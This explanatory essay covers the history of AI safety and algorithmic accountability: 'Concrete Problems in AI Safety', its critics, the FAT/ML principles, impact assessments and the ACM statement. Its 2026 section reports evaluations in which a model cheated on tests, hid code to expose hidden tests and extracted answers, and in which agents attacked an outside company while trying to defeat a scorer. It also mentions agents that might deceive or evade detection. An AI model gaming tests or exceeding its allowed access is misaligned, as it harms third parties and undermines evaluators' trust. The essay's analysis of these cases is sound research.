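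Amodei and colleagues argue that even a competent designer could choose a bad objective in these cases, because they have common causes that make good objectives hard to write. A robot can observe the office only through its sensors, so designers tend to base its reward on sensor readings. Measures also become unreliable when a system optimises them hard, which economists call Goodhart's law. The amount of bleach a robot uses may indicate how much it has cleaned, but if the designer rewards bleach use, the robot could pour bleach down the drain. Some objectives amplify themselves, as when software shows popular advertisements in larger type, which makes them more popular still. A capable agent could also tamper with whatever measures its reward, as Russell and colleagues had warned. Amodei and colleagues find this especially worrying when a person supplies the reward, because the agent then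 has an incentive to coerce that person.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" proposes about ten remedies for reward hacking, none of which is expected to be complete. Capping the reward rules out strategies that depend on enormous payoffs, but it would not stop a cleaning robot from closing its eyes to avoid seeing messes. Engineers could also plant a deliberate weakness as a "trip wire" and stop the agent if it exploits that weakness, but a sufficiently capable agent might recognise the trip wire, avoid it and cheat elsewhere.

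Scalable oversight is the problem of training an agent when careful evaluation takes too long to do every time. The cleaning robot should throw away stray candy wrappers but put aside stray phones, and the user can judge its work most reliably by inspecting the result for a few hours. If each inspection takes three hours, inspecting a thousand practice runs takes 3,000 hours. Inspecting one run in fifty takes 60 hours, but then the robot has to learn from something quicker to check in the other 980 runs, such as whether any dirt is visible. The paper's main proposal is semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which the agent sees its true reward only occasionally and learns which quick signals predict it. Sweeping dirt under the rug would make visible dirt a worse predictor of the user's verdict, so an agent that relied on that signal would have a reason not to do it. As a first experiment,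 the paper suggests showing an agent the reward in a random 10 percent of episodes of a simple control task and testing whether it learns nearly as fast as it does when it sees the reward in every episode.

Safe exploration is a problem because an agent has to try unfamiliar actions in order to learn. The robot should experiment with mopping strategies, but it should never put a wet mop in an electrical outlet. A common method, called epsilon-greedy, takes a random action some small fraction of the time. Suppose the robot does this in 5 percent of steps and has 20 actions to choose from, one of which is always disastrous. The chance of disaster is 0.05/20 = 0.0025 per step, and over 1,000 steps it is

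1 − 0.9975¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.92

A mistake during exploration loses an agent some points in a video game but may do much more harm in a building. Engineers usually prevent such harm by hard-coding a rule against the disastrous action, which works when they can foresee the disasters. They probably cannot do so for an agent running a power grid, so "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" reviews methods such as practising in simulation or exploring only where a trusted policy could recover from a mistake. The paper describes safe exploration as perhaps the most studied of its five problems.

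Distributional shift is a difference between the data a system was trained on and the data it meets in use. A cleaning robot might use strong materials that work on a factory floor but ruin an office, or try to wash a pet with soap because its training included no pets. Amodei and colleagues worry most that systems often fail in such cases while reporting high confidence. They want a system to perform well often on new data and to detect when it is performing badly.

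Statisticians have a partial solution. If only the mix of inputs x has changed between the training distribution p₀ and the new distribution p*, and the correct answer for each input is the same as before, an engineer can weight each training example by p*(x)/p₀(x). Suppose the robot trained on 90 percent hard floor and 10 percent carpet, with error rates of 2 and 20 percent, for 3.8 percent overall. In a building that is half carpet, the weights are 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56 for hard floor and 0.5/0.1 = 5 for carpet, and the expected error rate rises to 11 percent. But if the training data had no carpet at all, the weight would be infinite and the method would fail, as it would for the pet. Without labelled data from the new setting, an engineer also cannot test the assumption that correct answers stay the same. The paper treats that as a safety problem in itself, because a system that relies on the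 assumption can fail silently. It suggests testing better methods on speech recognisers, using noisy and accented recordings.

### The distance from superintelligence

Most public discussion of AI accidents had been about extreme scenarios, and the paper cites Bostrom's *Superintelligence* as its example. Amodei and colleagues write that researchers can discuss accidents productively without such scenarios, and that raising them can lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision", a complaint they note critics had already made. In *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, which announced the paper for Google, Olah (2016) similarly called most earlier discussion "very hypothetical and speculative".

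"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" differs from this literature more in tone than in substance. It takes several of its problems from there, including reward tampering and the design of agents with low impact on their surroundings, and it credits the Machine Intelligence Research Institute with studying some of the same issues "at a more philosophical level". The Future of Life Institute had also helped to fund Christiano's work. The paper omits the intelligence explosion, which Russell and colleagues had put cautiously at the end of their list, and gives the problem of agents that resist being switched off one sentence in parentheses.

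People who worried about extreme risks readily saw the connection. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a short post for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky (2016) recommended the paper to anyone who wanted to know how tractable the risks from advanced AI were. He disclosed that four of the authors were friends and technical advisors of the organisation. In *New AI Safety Research Agenda From Google Brain*, Krakovna (2016) wrote on the Future of Life Institute's website that the problems mattered for both near-term and long-term safety.

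Everyday examples suited an audience that included sceptics, and someone who feared superintelligence could value the same work for a different reason. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, a study of how AI might cause human extinction, Critch and Krueger (2020) later noted this pattern across the field. They wrote that work relevant to extinction usually bears on smaller problems too, so people tend to explain it through those problems to be concrete. They also warned that relying on present-day cases could create a false sense of security, because a technique that works on today's systems might fail on more powerful ones. Experiments with toy rooms cannot rule out such a failure.

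### The six neighbouring themes

On its other side, the agenda borders on the concerns of the accountability researchers. Amodei and colleagues say in the introduction that they "strongly support" work on privacy, security, fairness, economics and policy, but that their paper is about "another class of problem". Near the end, in a section called "Related Efforts", they list six themes that other researchers were pursuing:

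- **Privacy:** how to protect people when applying machine learning to sensitive data, such as medical records.
- **Fairness:** how to make sure that machine learning systems "don't discriminate".
- **Security:** what a malicious adversary can do to a machine learning system.
- **Abuse:** how to prevent people from using such systems to attack or harm others.
- **Transparency:** how to understand what complicated systems are doing.
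- **Policy:** how to predict and respond to the economic and social consequences.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" says that research on these topics has "both urgency and great promise" and predicts "fruitful intersection" with its own. It mentions discriminatory decisions by algorithms and cites work on them, but explicitly leaves the subject to others. The 2015 priorities never mention it.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" gives less explanation of why these themes form a different class. Its definition of an accident explains some of the exclusions. Security and abuse fall outside it because a criminal who fools a face recognition system or trains a program to break into websites intends the result. Policy also falls outside it, because policy concerns what governments and others do about machine learning, whereas an accident is something that a particular system does. The definition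 explains the exclusion of privacy less well. If a hospital's model reveals patients' records because of a flaw in its training, the behaviour is unintended, harmful and the result of poor design.

Critch and Krueger offer a different explanation for the usual boundary. Problems of fairness, accountability and transparency, they observe, mostly pose no direct risk to people's bodies or property, so researchers often don't count them as safety problems. This may describe the field, but it does not fit the 2016 paper very well. Amodei and colleagues include a physically harmless example among the harms of distributional shift, a language model that produces offensive text without detecting any problem. It seems more likely that they wanted a short list of problems they knew how to approach, and left fairness to researchers already working on it. They admit that the neighbouring themes "are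 closely related to or overlap with" accidents, so they did not regard the boundary as sharp.

### What the narrow scope bought, and what it cost

The main benefit of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* was that people could start work on the problems it described. OpenAI's announcement, *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016), said that many machine learning researchers had "wondered just how much safety research can be done today". The paper proposed a set of small experiments they could run. For side effects, it suggested a toy world in which an agent moves a block among vases, with a new random layout in every episode so that the agent cannot memorise where the vases are. OpenAI reported that some of the problems were already being added to Gym, its software for testing reinforcement learning agents.

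Others followed the same approach. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021), a practical guide that calls the paper a "landmark", describes a test from the AI Safety Gridworlds suite in which an agent has to reach a location without irreversibly changing its surroundings. The guide also mentions inverse reward design, a method that treats the given reward function as incomplete and avoids side effects "to some degree". This progress is modest, but other researchers can check it. A question such as how society should distribute the gains from automation, which appeared in the 2015 list, cannot be tested in an equivalent way.

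In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) examined the drawbacks of the 2016 paper's scope. Both were at the AI Now Institute, so their criticism came from the accountability side. For three of the five problems, they found real cases that seemed to fit the description and asked whether the paper's terms adequately described what had gone wrong.

They chose two car crashes as examples for safe exploration. In March 2018 an Uber test vehicle killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. Its software failed to identify a pedestrian crossing outside a crosswalk, and the human operator was looking at a phone. Federal investigators found that Uber's managers had a way to check on operators afterwards but "rarely did so", and they blamed an "inadequate safety culture". In the other crash, in Florida in May 2016, a Tesla on autopilot failed to distinguish a white truck from the sky.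 The driver could have overridden the system, but he had come to rely on it and did not react.

Raji and Dobbe's example for scalable oversight is an IBM Watson tool for cancer treatment, on which a Texas hospital spent $62 million over five years. Privacy law kept the developers from using patients' records, so they used medical guidelines and journal articles instead. Regulators then approved a new drug based on results from only 55 patients, four of whom had lung cancer. Doctors revised the guidelines for lung cancer, but four cases were too few to change the tool's recommendations. This example fits the 2016 description quite well, because the tool relied on an easily obtained proxy that failed to track the real goal. Raji and Dobbe also add an option that the 2016 paper hardly considers, deciding that machine learning is the wrong tool for the job.

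Raji and Dobbe disagree with the paper more deeply on side effects. Amodei and colleagues write as though a designer wants to avoid harm but lacks a good way to tell the robot. Raji and Dobbe reply that companies sometimes know about the harm and accept it because it falls on people with less power. They also count the harms of making a system, including low pay for the workers who label data and the energy used in training. Penalizing the robot's behaviour would not reduce these harms, because they arise before the robot acts.

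Raji and Dobbe's few chosen cases can show that a vocabulary is incomplete, but not how often it fails. The crashes are also doubtful examples of exploration, because neither car was trying an unfamiliar action to learn from it. A pedestrian outside a crosswalk or a white truck against a bright sky looks more like distributional shift. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also does not claim that technical fixes are enough. It says that good methods for side effects would "certainly not be a replacement for extensive testing". Even so, Raji and Dobbe identify a real gap, because the 2016 paper's three causes do not cover an organisation that has a monitoring system and neglects to use it. According to the crash investigators, this kind of failure killed someone in Tempe.

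### A longer list in 2021

Two of the six authors, Schulman and Steinhardt, returned to the subject five years later. Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, present their list as "a revised and expanded collection of concrete problems". They arrange it under four headings:

- **Robustness:** withstanding rare events and deliberate attacks.
- **Monitoring:** detecting anomalies, misuse and hidden features of a model.
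- **Alignment:** giving systems objectives that represent human values, and getting them to pursue those objectives safely.
- **Systemic safety:** using machine learning to reduce dangers in a system's surroundings, such as cyberattacks and poor decisions by institutions.

Most of the 2016 problems remain in some form. Distributional shift is now part of robustness, while reward hacking (now "proxy gaming") and side effects are part of alignment. Safe exploration and scalable oversight no longer have their own headings. By this time, reward hacking had a well-known example from a boat-racing game, in which an agent earned a high score without finishing the race, while going the wrong way, catching fire and hitting other boats.

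The new material comes largely from the growth of language models. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) gained some ability to do arithmetic as it grew, although nobody had explicitly trained it to. They conclude that researchers should search models for abilities their makers don't know about. They also want models to state what they actually "believe", and they warn that an agent trained to win human approval might learn to deceive, because deception can earn approval.

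Hendrycks and colleagues define their field as research on making the adoption of machine learning more beneficial, "with emphasis on long-term and long-tail risks". Because this definition is no longer limited to accidents, it includes deliberate harm, and security and much of abuse, both outside the paper in 2016, are now central. It also covers some of transparency, through the search for hidden features. They discuss organisations too, though mainly as users of better tools. They describe how Boeing, under pressure from competitors, cut corners on the 737 MAX, whose two crashes killed 346 people, but the research they propose is still machine learning research.

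Hendrycks and colleagues "strongly support" work on privacy, fairness, policy and ethics but exclude it "for purposes of scope", which is almost exactly what the 2016 paper had said. Fairness does appear under alignment, in a short list of values that systems might learn, along with wellbeing and people getting what they deserve. A researcher could start from there and reach the questions about classifiers raised at the FAT/ML workshops. But their paper treats fairness as something for a model to learn and does not propose measuring whether existing systems treat people fairly.

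### The five problems in 2026

In 2016, Olah called the five problems "minor issues today". This is no longer true of reward hacking. METR (2026), an independent evaluator of AI models, reported in June that it found a higher rate of cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions, and this code revealed the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

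Cheating was common enough to make the measurement unreliable. METR estimates a model's 50 percent time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. The test uses over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. When METR counted cheating as failure, as it normally does, the estimate was about 11.3 hours. When it discarded the runs with cheating, the estimate was 71 hours, with a 95 percent interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. When it counted cheating as success, the estimate passed 270 hours, far beyond what the tasks can measure. METR considers none of these figures robust.

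METR could count only the cheating it detected, and it says the wording of prompts and tasks can affect the rate. OpenAI had to approve the report before publication, although METR states that the review did not change its conclusions. Reward hacking in the 2016 sense is about the objective a system is built to maximise, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol was taking a test. Still, its behaviour closely matches the 2016 description of solutions that are "valid in some literal sense" but defeat the designer's purpose.

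METR took some comfort from how openly the model misbehaved, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse behavior. By the same reasoning, a later model that cheated much less might be more worrying, since it might have learned to avoid detection. The 2016 paper had raised the same difficulty with trip wires.

In a more serious case in July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published in August, concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the automated scorer worked. Their effort to defeat the scorer harmed a company that had no part in the test, whereas in 2016 an agent tampering with the machinery of its own reward was mostly a theoretical worry.

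The investigation is also evidence about scalable oversight. The three investigators had far more material than they could read in their few days at OpenAI, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as "often-unreliable". "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" used the example of a cleaning robot to describe this situation, in which careful human judgement is too slow and a quicker substitute takes its place.

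Neither report tests side effects, safe exploration or distributional shift as separate problems. The causes of the July attack are still uncertain. According to the technology news site The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to examine whether particular reinforcement learning runs reinforced such behaviour. If so, the 2016 paper's diagnosis of a wrong objective would apply directly. But METR also found that many of the agents had received tasks that were unintentionally impossible. If training had rarely included impossible tasks, distributional shift may have contributed too.

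## The FAT/ML Principles for Accountable Algorithms (2016)

Amodei and colleagues had left fairness to the researchers already working on it. In July 2016, a month after their paper appeared, some of those researchers attended a week-long seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a computer science conference centre in Germany. Schloss Dagstuhl's web page for the seminar, *Data, Responsibly* (2016), lists 39 participants, including all thirteen people who wrote the FAT/ML principles.

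The text began at this seminar. Abiteboul, Miklau and colleagues (2016) edited the seminar's report, which has short accounts of seven working groups. Diakopoulos and Friedler wrote the account on accountable algorithms and credited the other eleven as collaborators. Their account contains the final five principles almost word for word, and two that the group later dropped. It does not contain the Social Impact Statement, which the group probably drafted afterwards. The list was down to five by 17 November, when Diakopoulos and Friedler (2016) presented it to readers of *MIT Technology Review* in *How to Hold Algorithms Accountable*.

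Two of the thirteen authors, Solon Barocas at Microsoft Research and Cong Yu at Google, worked in industry. Most of the thirteen were computer scientists, and the seminar's organisers had particularly wanted contributions from data management researchers. That may be why the text has more practical advice on where data come from and how to check them than on how to train a model.

### "The algorithm did it"

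The principles follow from the premise that people design algorithms and create the data behind them, so there is "always a human ultimately responsible" for a decision that an algorithm makes or informs. "The algorithm did it" is therefore no excuse, even when the algorithm learned its rule from data.

The complaint behind this premise was twenty years old. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) traces it to a 1996 paper by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who also co-wrote the 2022 paper. Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability in a computerised society. Many people contribute to a system, so it is hard to attribute a harm to any one of them. Developers dismiss errors as unavoidable "bugs". People blame the computer as though it were a moral agent. Software companies claim ownership of their products but disclaim liability for them.

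The premise directly addresses the practice of blaming computers, but it is harder to defend when many people contribute to a system. Suppose a hiring filter wrongly rejects good candidates. A vendor trained the model, the employer supplied records of past promotions, and a recruiter chose the cut-off score. Perhaps each of them took reasonable care. Nissenbaum, following the philosopher Joel Feinberg, holds that people are to blame for a harm only if they caused it by a faulty action. By that standard there may be nobody to blame, and the premise is false if "responsible" means "blameworthy".

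The principle of responsibility is more plausible as a rule that somebody must always answer for the result, and Diakopoulos and Friedler read it roughly this way. They write that it is "not a statement about legal responsibility", and that it concerns redress, public dialogue and the authority to change a system. A company could satisfy it by giving one member of the technical team that authority and publishing the person's contact details. An injured person would then not have to work out who made the mistake. But a company could also appoint a junior employee to take complaints and give that employee no power. The Social Impact Statement includes a question about who can decide on changes at each stage, which partly guards against this.

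### The five principles

"Principles for Accountable Algorithms", which has thirteen authors, calls its five principles equally important. It proposes that an algorithm's creators apply them by writing a Social Impact Statement, which has guiding questions under each principle and suggests first steps. The creators should work on the statement at least three times: at the design stage, before launch and after launch. They should publish it when the system launches.

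The responsibility principle requires a visible way for outsiders to seek redress and a designated person inside the organisation who can provide it promptly. The suggested steps include a "sunset plan" for after active development ends, when the system may still be running and its data may still exist.

The explainability principle requires developers to be able to explain decisions, and the data behind them, in non-technical terms. It does not specify what an explanation must achieve. Another working group at Dagstuhl, which included two of the thirteen, had discussed several possible purposes. An explanation might describe how the algorithm works, account for one decision, or tell a rejected applicant how to do better next time. For a decision tree, the explanation could be the path that led to the decision, but for a more opaque model it might only be a list of the attributes that mattered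 most. The Social Impact Statement asks developers to consider whether a directly interpretable model would be adequate. Developers should also give people a way to see and change the data held about them.

The accuracy principle requires developers to identify, log and describe the sources of error and uncertainty, so that they can plan for expected and worst cases. Its name is misleading, because it sets no limit on errors. The name in the Dagstuhl version, "Error and Uncertainty", was clearer. One step is to check a random sample of the data by hand and publish the error rate. Another is a sensitivity analysis, which measures how uncertainty in the inputs affects the output. For example, if misreading one year of work experience changes a candidate's score from 70 to 40, developers should know this before they rely on the score.

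For auditability, the creators should document an interface that lets other people's software send test cases, and their terms of service should allow researchers to run automated audits. If openness would expose sensitive information, a designated third party could do the audit instead. Diakopoulos and Friedler compare this with accounting, in which private auditors give the public some assurance without publishing a company's books.

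The fairness principle requires that decisions "do not create discriminatory or unjust impacts" across demographic groups. The thirteen authors give no formal definition of fairness, and say they left some terms "purposefully under-specified" so that the principles would apply broadly. They may also have wanted to avoid committing every developer to the assumptions behind a single definition. In a talk at the same seminar, based on work with Carlos Scheidegger, Friedler and Suresh Venkatasubramanian argued that the definitions of fairness in different papers seemed mutually incompatible. Each definition depends on assumptions about how the data relate to qualities that nobody can observe directly, such as whether a test score reflects ability equally well in both groups.

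### A statement for a hiring filter

Suppose a company wants software to choose which job applicants to interview. Before launch, it runs a trial with 800 applicants and interviews all of them, whatever the filter recommends. A panel then judges who is suitable. Without such a trial, the company would never learn about the good candidates that its filter rejected. The core of its statement before launch might read:

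- Responsibility: The head of recruitment can change or suspend the filter. Rejected applicants can write to her, and a recruiter will reread their applications within ten days.
- Explainability: We tell each rejected applicant which three factors lowered the score most. We trained the filter on five years of our own hiring records.
- Accuracy: We checked 500 records by hand and found mistakes in 15, or 3 percent. The filter disagreed with the panel on 15 percent of applicants. In a realistic worst case, a mistake in reading one common type of CV would exclude hundreds of good applicants before we noticed.
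- Auditability: Researchers may send invented applications through our test interface.
- Fairness: We compared errors for two groups of applicants, A and B, and publish the results below.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable applicants | 300 | 100 |
| Suitable but rejected (false negatives) | 30 | 25 |
| False negative rate | 10% | 25% |
| Unsuitable applicants | 300 | 100 |
| Unsuitable but recommended (false positives) | 60 | 5 |
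| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |
| All errors | 90 of 600 (15%) | 30 of 200 (15%) |

The filter makes mistakes equally often in both groups, so a company that looked only at total errors would find nothing wrong. But a suitable applicant from group B is two and a half times as likely to be rejected as one from group A. The filter also wrongly recommends unsuitable applicants from group A more often. Half of each group is suitable, yet the filter recommends 55 percent of group A and 40 percent of group B. This is why the Social Impact Statement asks for the types of error as well as the rates.

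The company must also report its uncertainty. With samples of this size, an approximate 95 percent interval for the gap in false negative rates runs from 6 to 24 percentage points. The gap is probably real, but the company can't say precisely how large it is.

The company could lower the cut-off score for everyone. Suppose this halves the false negatives in group A to 15 and reduces those in group B to 15, while false positives rise to 105 in group A and 15 in group B. The gap in false negative rates falls from 15 points to 10, and the company has 80 more people to interview, of whom 25 are suitable. The principles don't specify whether a gap of 10 points is acceptable or how many interviews are worth holding to reduce it, so a developer who follows every step still has to decide.

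The whole table also depends on the panel's judgments. If the panel underrates people from group B, some of that group's 100 "unsuitable" applicants were suitable, and the filter may treat the group worse than the figures show. The statement's question about the "provenance and veracity" of data should raise this possibility, though the trial data alone could not settle it.

The company should review the filter again after launch, partly because applicants will learn what it rewards and rewrite their CVs. Matias and Wright (2022), in *Impact Assessment of Human-Algorithm Feedback Loops*, conclude that nobody can yet reliably predict how people and adaptive algorithms will affect each other. A forecast made at the design stage is therefore a weak basis for approving such a system, which supports the third review required by the Principles.

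### Privacy and human experimentation

*Principles for Accountable Algorithms and a Social Impact Statement for Algorithms* explicitly leaves two topics off its list, privacy and the impact of human experimentation, because they are "well-covered elsewhere". It still encourages developers to consider them.

This was a real choice, since both topics were full principles in the Dagstuhl version. One required developers to protect users' privacy in decisions and in data inferred about them. The other required them to consider the ethics of experiments in advance, including possible harm to users and how to disclose it. Such experiments are common in software, as when a company shows two versions of a ranking to different users to see which works better.

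The reason for the exclusions is fairly convincing for privacy, which had its own laws and research field. It is less convincing for experimentation, because the principles are for developers and product managers, many of whom work in companies without the ethics boards that review research on people at universities.

Leaving out privacy also hides its conflict with the principles that were included. To fill in the table above, the company has to know which group each applicant belongs to, and the suggested attributes include religion and gender identity. Auditability may require it to release a sample of its training data, which could consist of real people's applications. The FAT/ML Principles suggest a designated third party for audits in sensitive cases, but offer no similar advice on collecting the attributes.

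### Worst cases and unintended consequences

Much of the statement would be familiar to a safety researcher. Developers should describe "realistic worst case scenarios", report the system's confidence in its decisions, plan for "unintended consequences" with monitoring after launch, and allow audits without opening the system to "unwarranted manipulation". In June, Amodei and colleagues had worried about systems that fail on unfamiliar data while reporting high confidence. Asking developers about confidence could reveal the same fault in a hiring filter.

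"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" mainly calls for methods that make a system safer or able to detect its own failures, while the FAT/ML principles assign a person to notice the failure and respond. The two approaches depend on each other, because the person needs some signal that the system is failing. Cooper and colleagues similarly argue that research on robustness, including distributional shift, matters for accountability even when the researchers do not mention it, because researchers have to state exactly what they expect of a model before they can identify a deviation.

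### Whether to build the system

One objection is that the principles assume the system will be built. Greene, Hoffmann and Stark (2019), in *Better, Nicer, Clearer, Fairer*, examined seven public statements of values for AI, including FAT/ML's. They found "little sense" in the statements that anyone could limit or constrain the technology, and thought the involvement of AI companies might be one reason. That explanation is weaker for FAT/ML than for a consortium of technology companies, since only two of the FAT/ML statement's thirteen authors worked in industry.

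The satirical paper *A Mulching Proposal* (Keyes, Hutson and Durbin, 2019) makes the point more vividly by describing a system that is made fair, accountable and transparent but still kills people. A fictional company uses an algorithm to identify elderly people with few social connections, then sends drones to collect them and turns them into food. The first audit finds that the algorithm selects 44.6 percent of white men who are not transgender but only 2.2 percent of white transgender men, so the engineers add data until the rates are close. For accountability, victims get ten seconds to contest their selection, and relatives get thirty days to appeal. For transparency, the drone lists the variables that the algorithm considered.

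Keyes and colleagues cite the FAT/ML principles as one of the standards they mock. Applying the principles as written would reveal some of what their fictional auditors miss. Those auditors compare only race and gender, whereas the Social Impact Statement includes the question of whether any particular groups may be disadvantaged, and the elderly plainly are. The principles also define accountability to include mitigating harm, which no honest developer could claim to have done here.

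But the objection still holds on this reading. The fairness principle compares groups, so a system that harmed every group equally would satisfy it. None of the guiding questions is about whether the system should exist. The sunset plan covers a product at the end of its useful life. The power to make "necessary changes" at the design stage could include cancellation, but the Principles never suggest this. The hiring company could complete every step without considering whether its recruiters should read the applications themselves instead.

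### Who enforces the statement

The principles are also not binding. Cooper and colleagues discuss an influential definition of accountability by the political scientist Mark Bovens. For Bovens, an actor is accountable to a forum, such as a regulator, court or journalist, when the actor has an enforceable obligation to explain itself and answer the forum's questions, and may face sanctions. The Social Impact Statement identifies an actor, requires an explanation, and gives users and researchers some means of asking questions, but it creates no enforceable obligation and contains no sanctions.

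The authors could reply that publication itself puts pressure on a company. If the hiring company publishes a false negative rate of 25 percent for one group, journalists and applicants can demand a lower rate, and auditors can check the figure. This works only for companies that publish, and Diakopoulos himself did not expect companies to volunteer embarrassing facts. Less than two weeks after the *MIT Technology Review* article, Shneiderman's *The dangers of faulty, biased, or malicious algorithms requires independent oversight* (2016) called for outside supervision.

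Later researchers on impact assessments have mostly agreed that an outside body needs power over developers. According to a summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 5)* (2021), Jacob Metcalf and colleagues hold that such assessments depend on forums that can compel developers to change their systems. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) describes an older practice, in which US law made agencies respond formally to every comment they received on an environmental impact statement. This opened the agencies' decisions to outsiders. The FAT/ML principles call for published contact details but do not require a company to reply to people who write to it.

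### Impact statements after 2016

There is little evidence that companies adopted this statement. The OECD lists *Principles for Accountable Algorithms and a Social Impact Statement for Algorithms* in its catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI with no recorded use cases, though companies may have used the statement without telling the OECD.

The general idea of assessing social impact was adopted much more widely. In 2018, the AI Now Institute proposed impact assessments for public agencies. *The "Collections as ML Data" Checklist for Machine Learning & Cultural Heritage* (2022) lists that proposal and the Social Impact Statement as examples of the same method. In 2020, the NeurIPS conference asked researchers to include a statement on the broader impact of their work. Microsoft published an impact assessment guide and template in 2022.

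Canada went further and made an assessment compulsory within its government. Officials who want to use an automated decision system must first answer about 80 questions, as *A Review of the Role of Causality in Developing Trustworthy AI Systems* (2023) describes. Their answers are used to calculate one score for the risks of automation and another for how well the project manages them.

Making an assessment mandatory did not guarantee that it would be thorough. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* examines a completed Canadian assessment of software that reads employee reviews, and finds little discussion of why the system might produce undesirable effects. Agencies must state on the form whether they have documented processes for unexpected impacts, but they need not provide the design details that might explain those impacts. The form also does not ensure that designers keep monitoring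 and updating the system. The voluntary 2016 text went further on both points by calling on developers to identify sources of error and to revise the statement after launch.

Laws covering private companies have come more slowly. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires public bodies to assess how a high-risk system will affect fundamental rights before first using it, and to notify a regulator of the results. Banks and insurers have the same duty for some uses, but an ordinary private employer that uses a hiring filter does not. In the United States, the Algorithmic Accountability Act would require large companies to assess systems used in employment decisions, but it was still a bill when its sponsors reintroduced it in 2025.

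## The ACM statement on algorithmic transparency and accountability (2017)

Eight weeks after Diakopoulos and Friedler presented the FAT/ML principles to readers of *MIT Technology Review*, ACM's US Public Policy Council issued its own list of seven principles. The two-page *Statement on Algorithmic Transparency and Accountability* (2017) is dated 12 January. The council, which deals with the US government on computing policy, had approved a working group on AI and algorithmic accountability in June 2016. Jeanna Matthews, a computer scientist at Clarkson University who co-chaired the group, co-wrote the statement, according to UnBias' *USACM panel on algorithmic transparency and accountability* (2017), a web page from a British research project. ACM cautions that the council's statements do not necessarily represent the views of the organization as a whole.

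ACM's European policy committee endorsed the text on 25 May, and the two bodies rereleased it as a joint statement with the same principles. According to ACM SIGAI's *Algorithmic Transparency and Accountability* (2017), Renee Dopplick, ACM's director of public policy, told members that the joint release would help expand "our policy and media impacts".

### The seven principles

The council begins from the problem that outsiders often cannot see how an algorithm reaches its decisions. The algorithm may be hard to explain, openness may be expensive or give away trade secrets, and disclosing the inputs may violate someone's privacy. Several of the principles are ways of coping with this:

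- Awareness: Everyone involved with "analytic systems", from owners to users, should know how bias can enter them and what harm it can do.
- Access and redress: Regulators should encourage ways for people to question decisions that harm them and to obtain redress.
- Accountability: Institutions should answer for the decisions of the algorithms they use, even if they cannot explain those decisions in detail.
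- Explanation: The council encourages institutions to explain both an algorithm's general procedure and its individual decisions, particularly in public policy.
- Data provenance: Builders should keep a description of how they collected the training data and examine what biases the collection may have introduced. Public scrutiny is the best way to find mistakes, but privacy, trade secrets or the risk that people will game the system can justify restricting access to qualified people.
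- Auditability: There should be records of models, algorithms, data and decisions, so that an auditor can examine them when someone suspects harm. The council does not specify who should keep the records or who should audit them.
- Validation and testing: Institutions should validate their models rigorously, document the results, and routinely test for discriminatory harm. The council encourages them to publish these tests.

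In *Patterns and Anti-Patterns, Principles and Pitfalls*, Matthews gives examples of what happens when institutions neglect such principles. E-Verify, a US government system that checks whether employees may legally work, shows why redress matters. Between 2006 and 2016, legal workers lost about 130,000 jobs because of its errors and had their employment delayed in 580,000 more. Many of these errors occurred because employers gave workers no chance to correct the records. E-Verify doesn't use AI, which suggests that redress is needed even when the algorithm is simple.

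Matthews illustrates explanation with an experiment in which researchers deliberately trained a classifier on pictures of wolves in snow and dogs without snow. Software that marked the parts of each picture that had most influenced the classifier highlighted the snow. People were much more likely to trust the classifier when they saw only its answers, without the highlighting. For testing, she cites a study that found that some commercial facial recognition software had an error rate of 34.7 percent for dark-skinned women and 0.8 percent for light-skinned men, a difference that a single overall error rate would have hidden.

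A column in Communications of the ACM, the society's magazine, explains the principles in more detail and makes some of them stricter. The statement encourages explanations, but the column requires that people be able to communicate an algorithm's logic "in human terms", however complex the algorithm is. For testing, the column recommends red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers, and checks on unusual cases.

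### Comparison with the FAT/ML principles

| FAT/ML principle | Nearest ACM principle | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Accountability; access and redress | FAT/ML wants a designated person who can provide redress. ACM holds the institution responsible and asks regulators to encourage redress. |
| Explainability | Explanation | FAT/ML requires explanations in non-technical terms. ACM encourages explanations and leaves their language open. |
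| Accuracy | Validation and testing | FAT/ML wants developers to describe error and uncertainty and plan for worst cases. ACM wants validated models and documented results. |
| Auditability | Auditability | FAT/ML wants an interface for outside tests. ACM wants records. |
| Fairness | Validation and testing | FAT/ML rules out discriminatory impacts. ACM requires tests for them. |
| No equivalent | Awareness | ACM extends this duty to users and other stakeholders. |
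| A guiding question, not a principle | Data provenance | ACM makes this a separate duty of the builder. |

The overlap does not show that the council copied the earlier list. The statement cites only a US Federal Trade Commission report on big data, and both groups were responding to the same public debate. They were in contact later, since Diakopoulos spoke at a council panel in September 2017.

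The council's most useful addition was record-keeping. Testing a system from outside shows how it behaves now, but an applicant who was denied a loan in March needs to know how it behaved then. Testing can't show that if the bank has since retrained its model and deleted the old version. An auditor can rerun the case if the bank kept the old model, the data and the decision. Records alone are less useful for finding problems that nobody suspects yet, which researchers can do with the interface that FAT/ML proposed.

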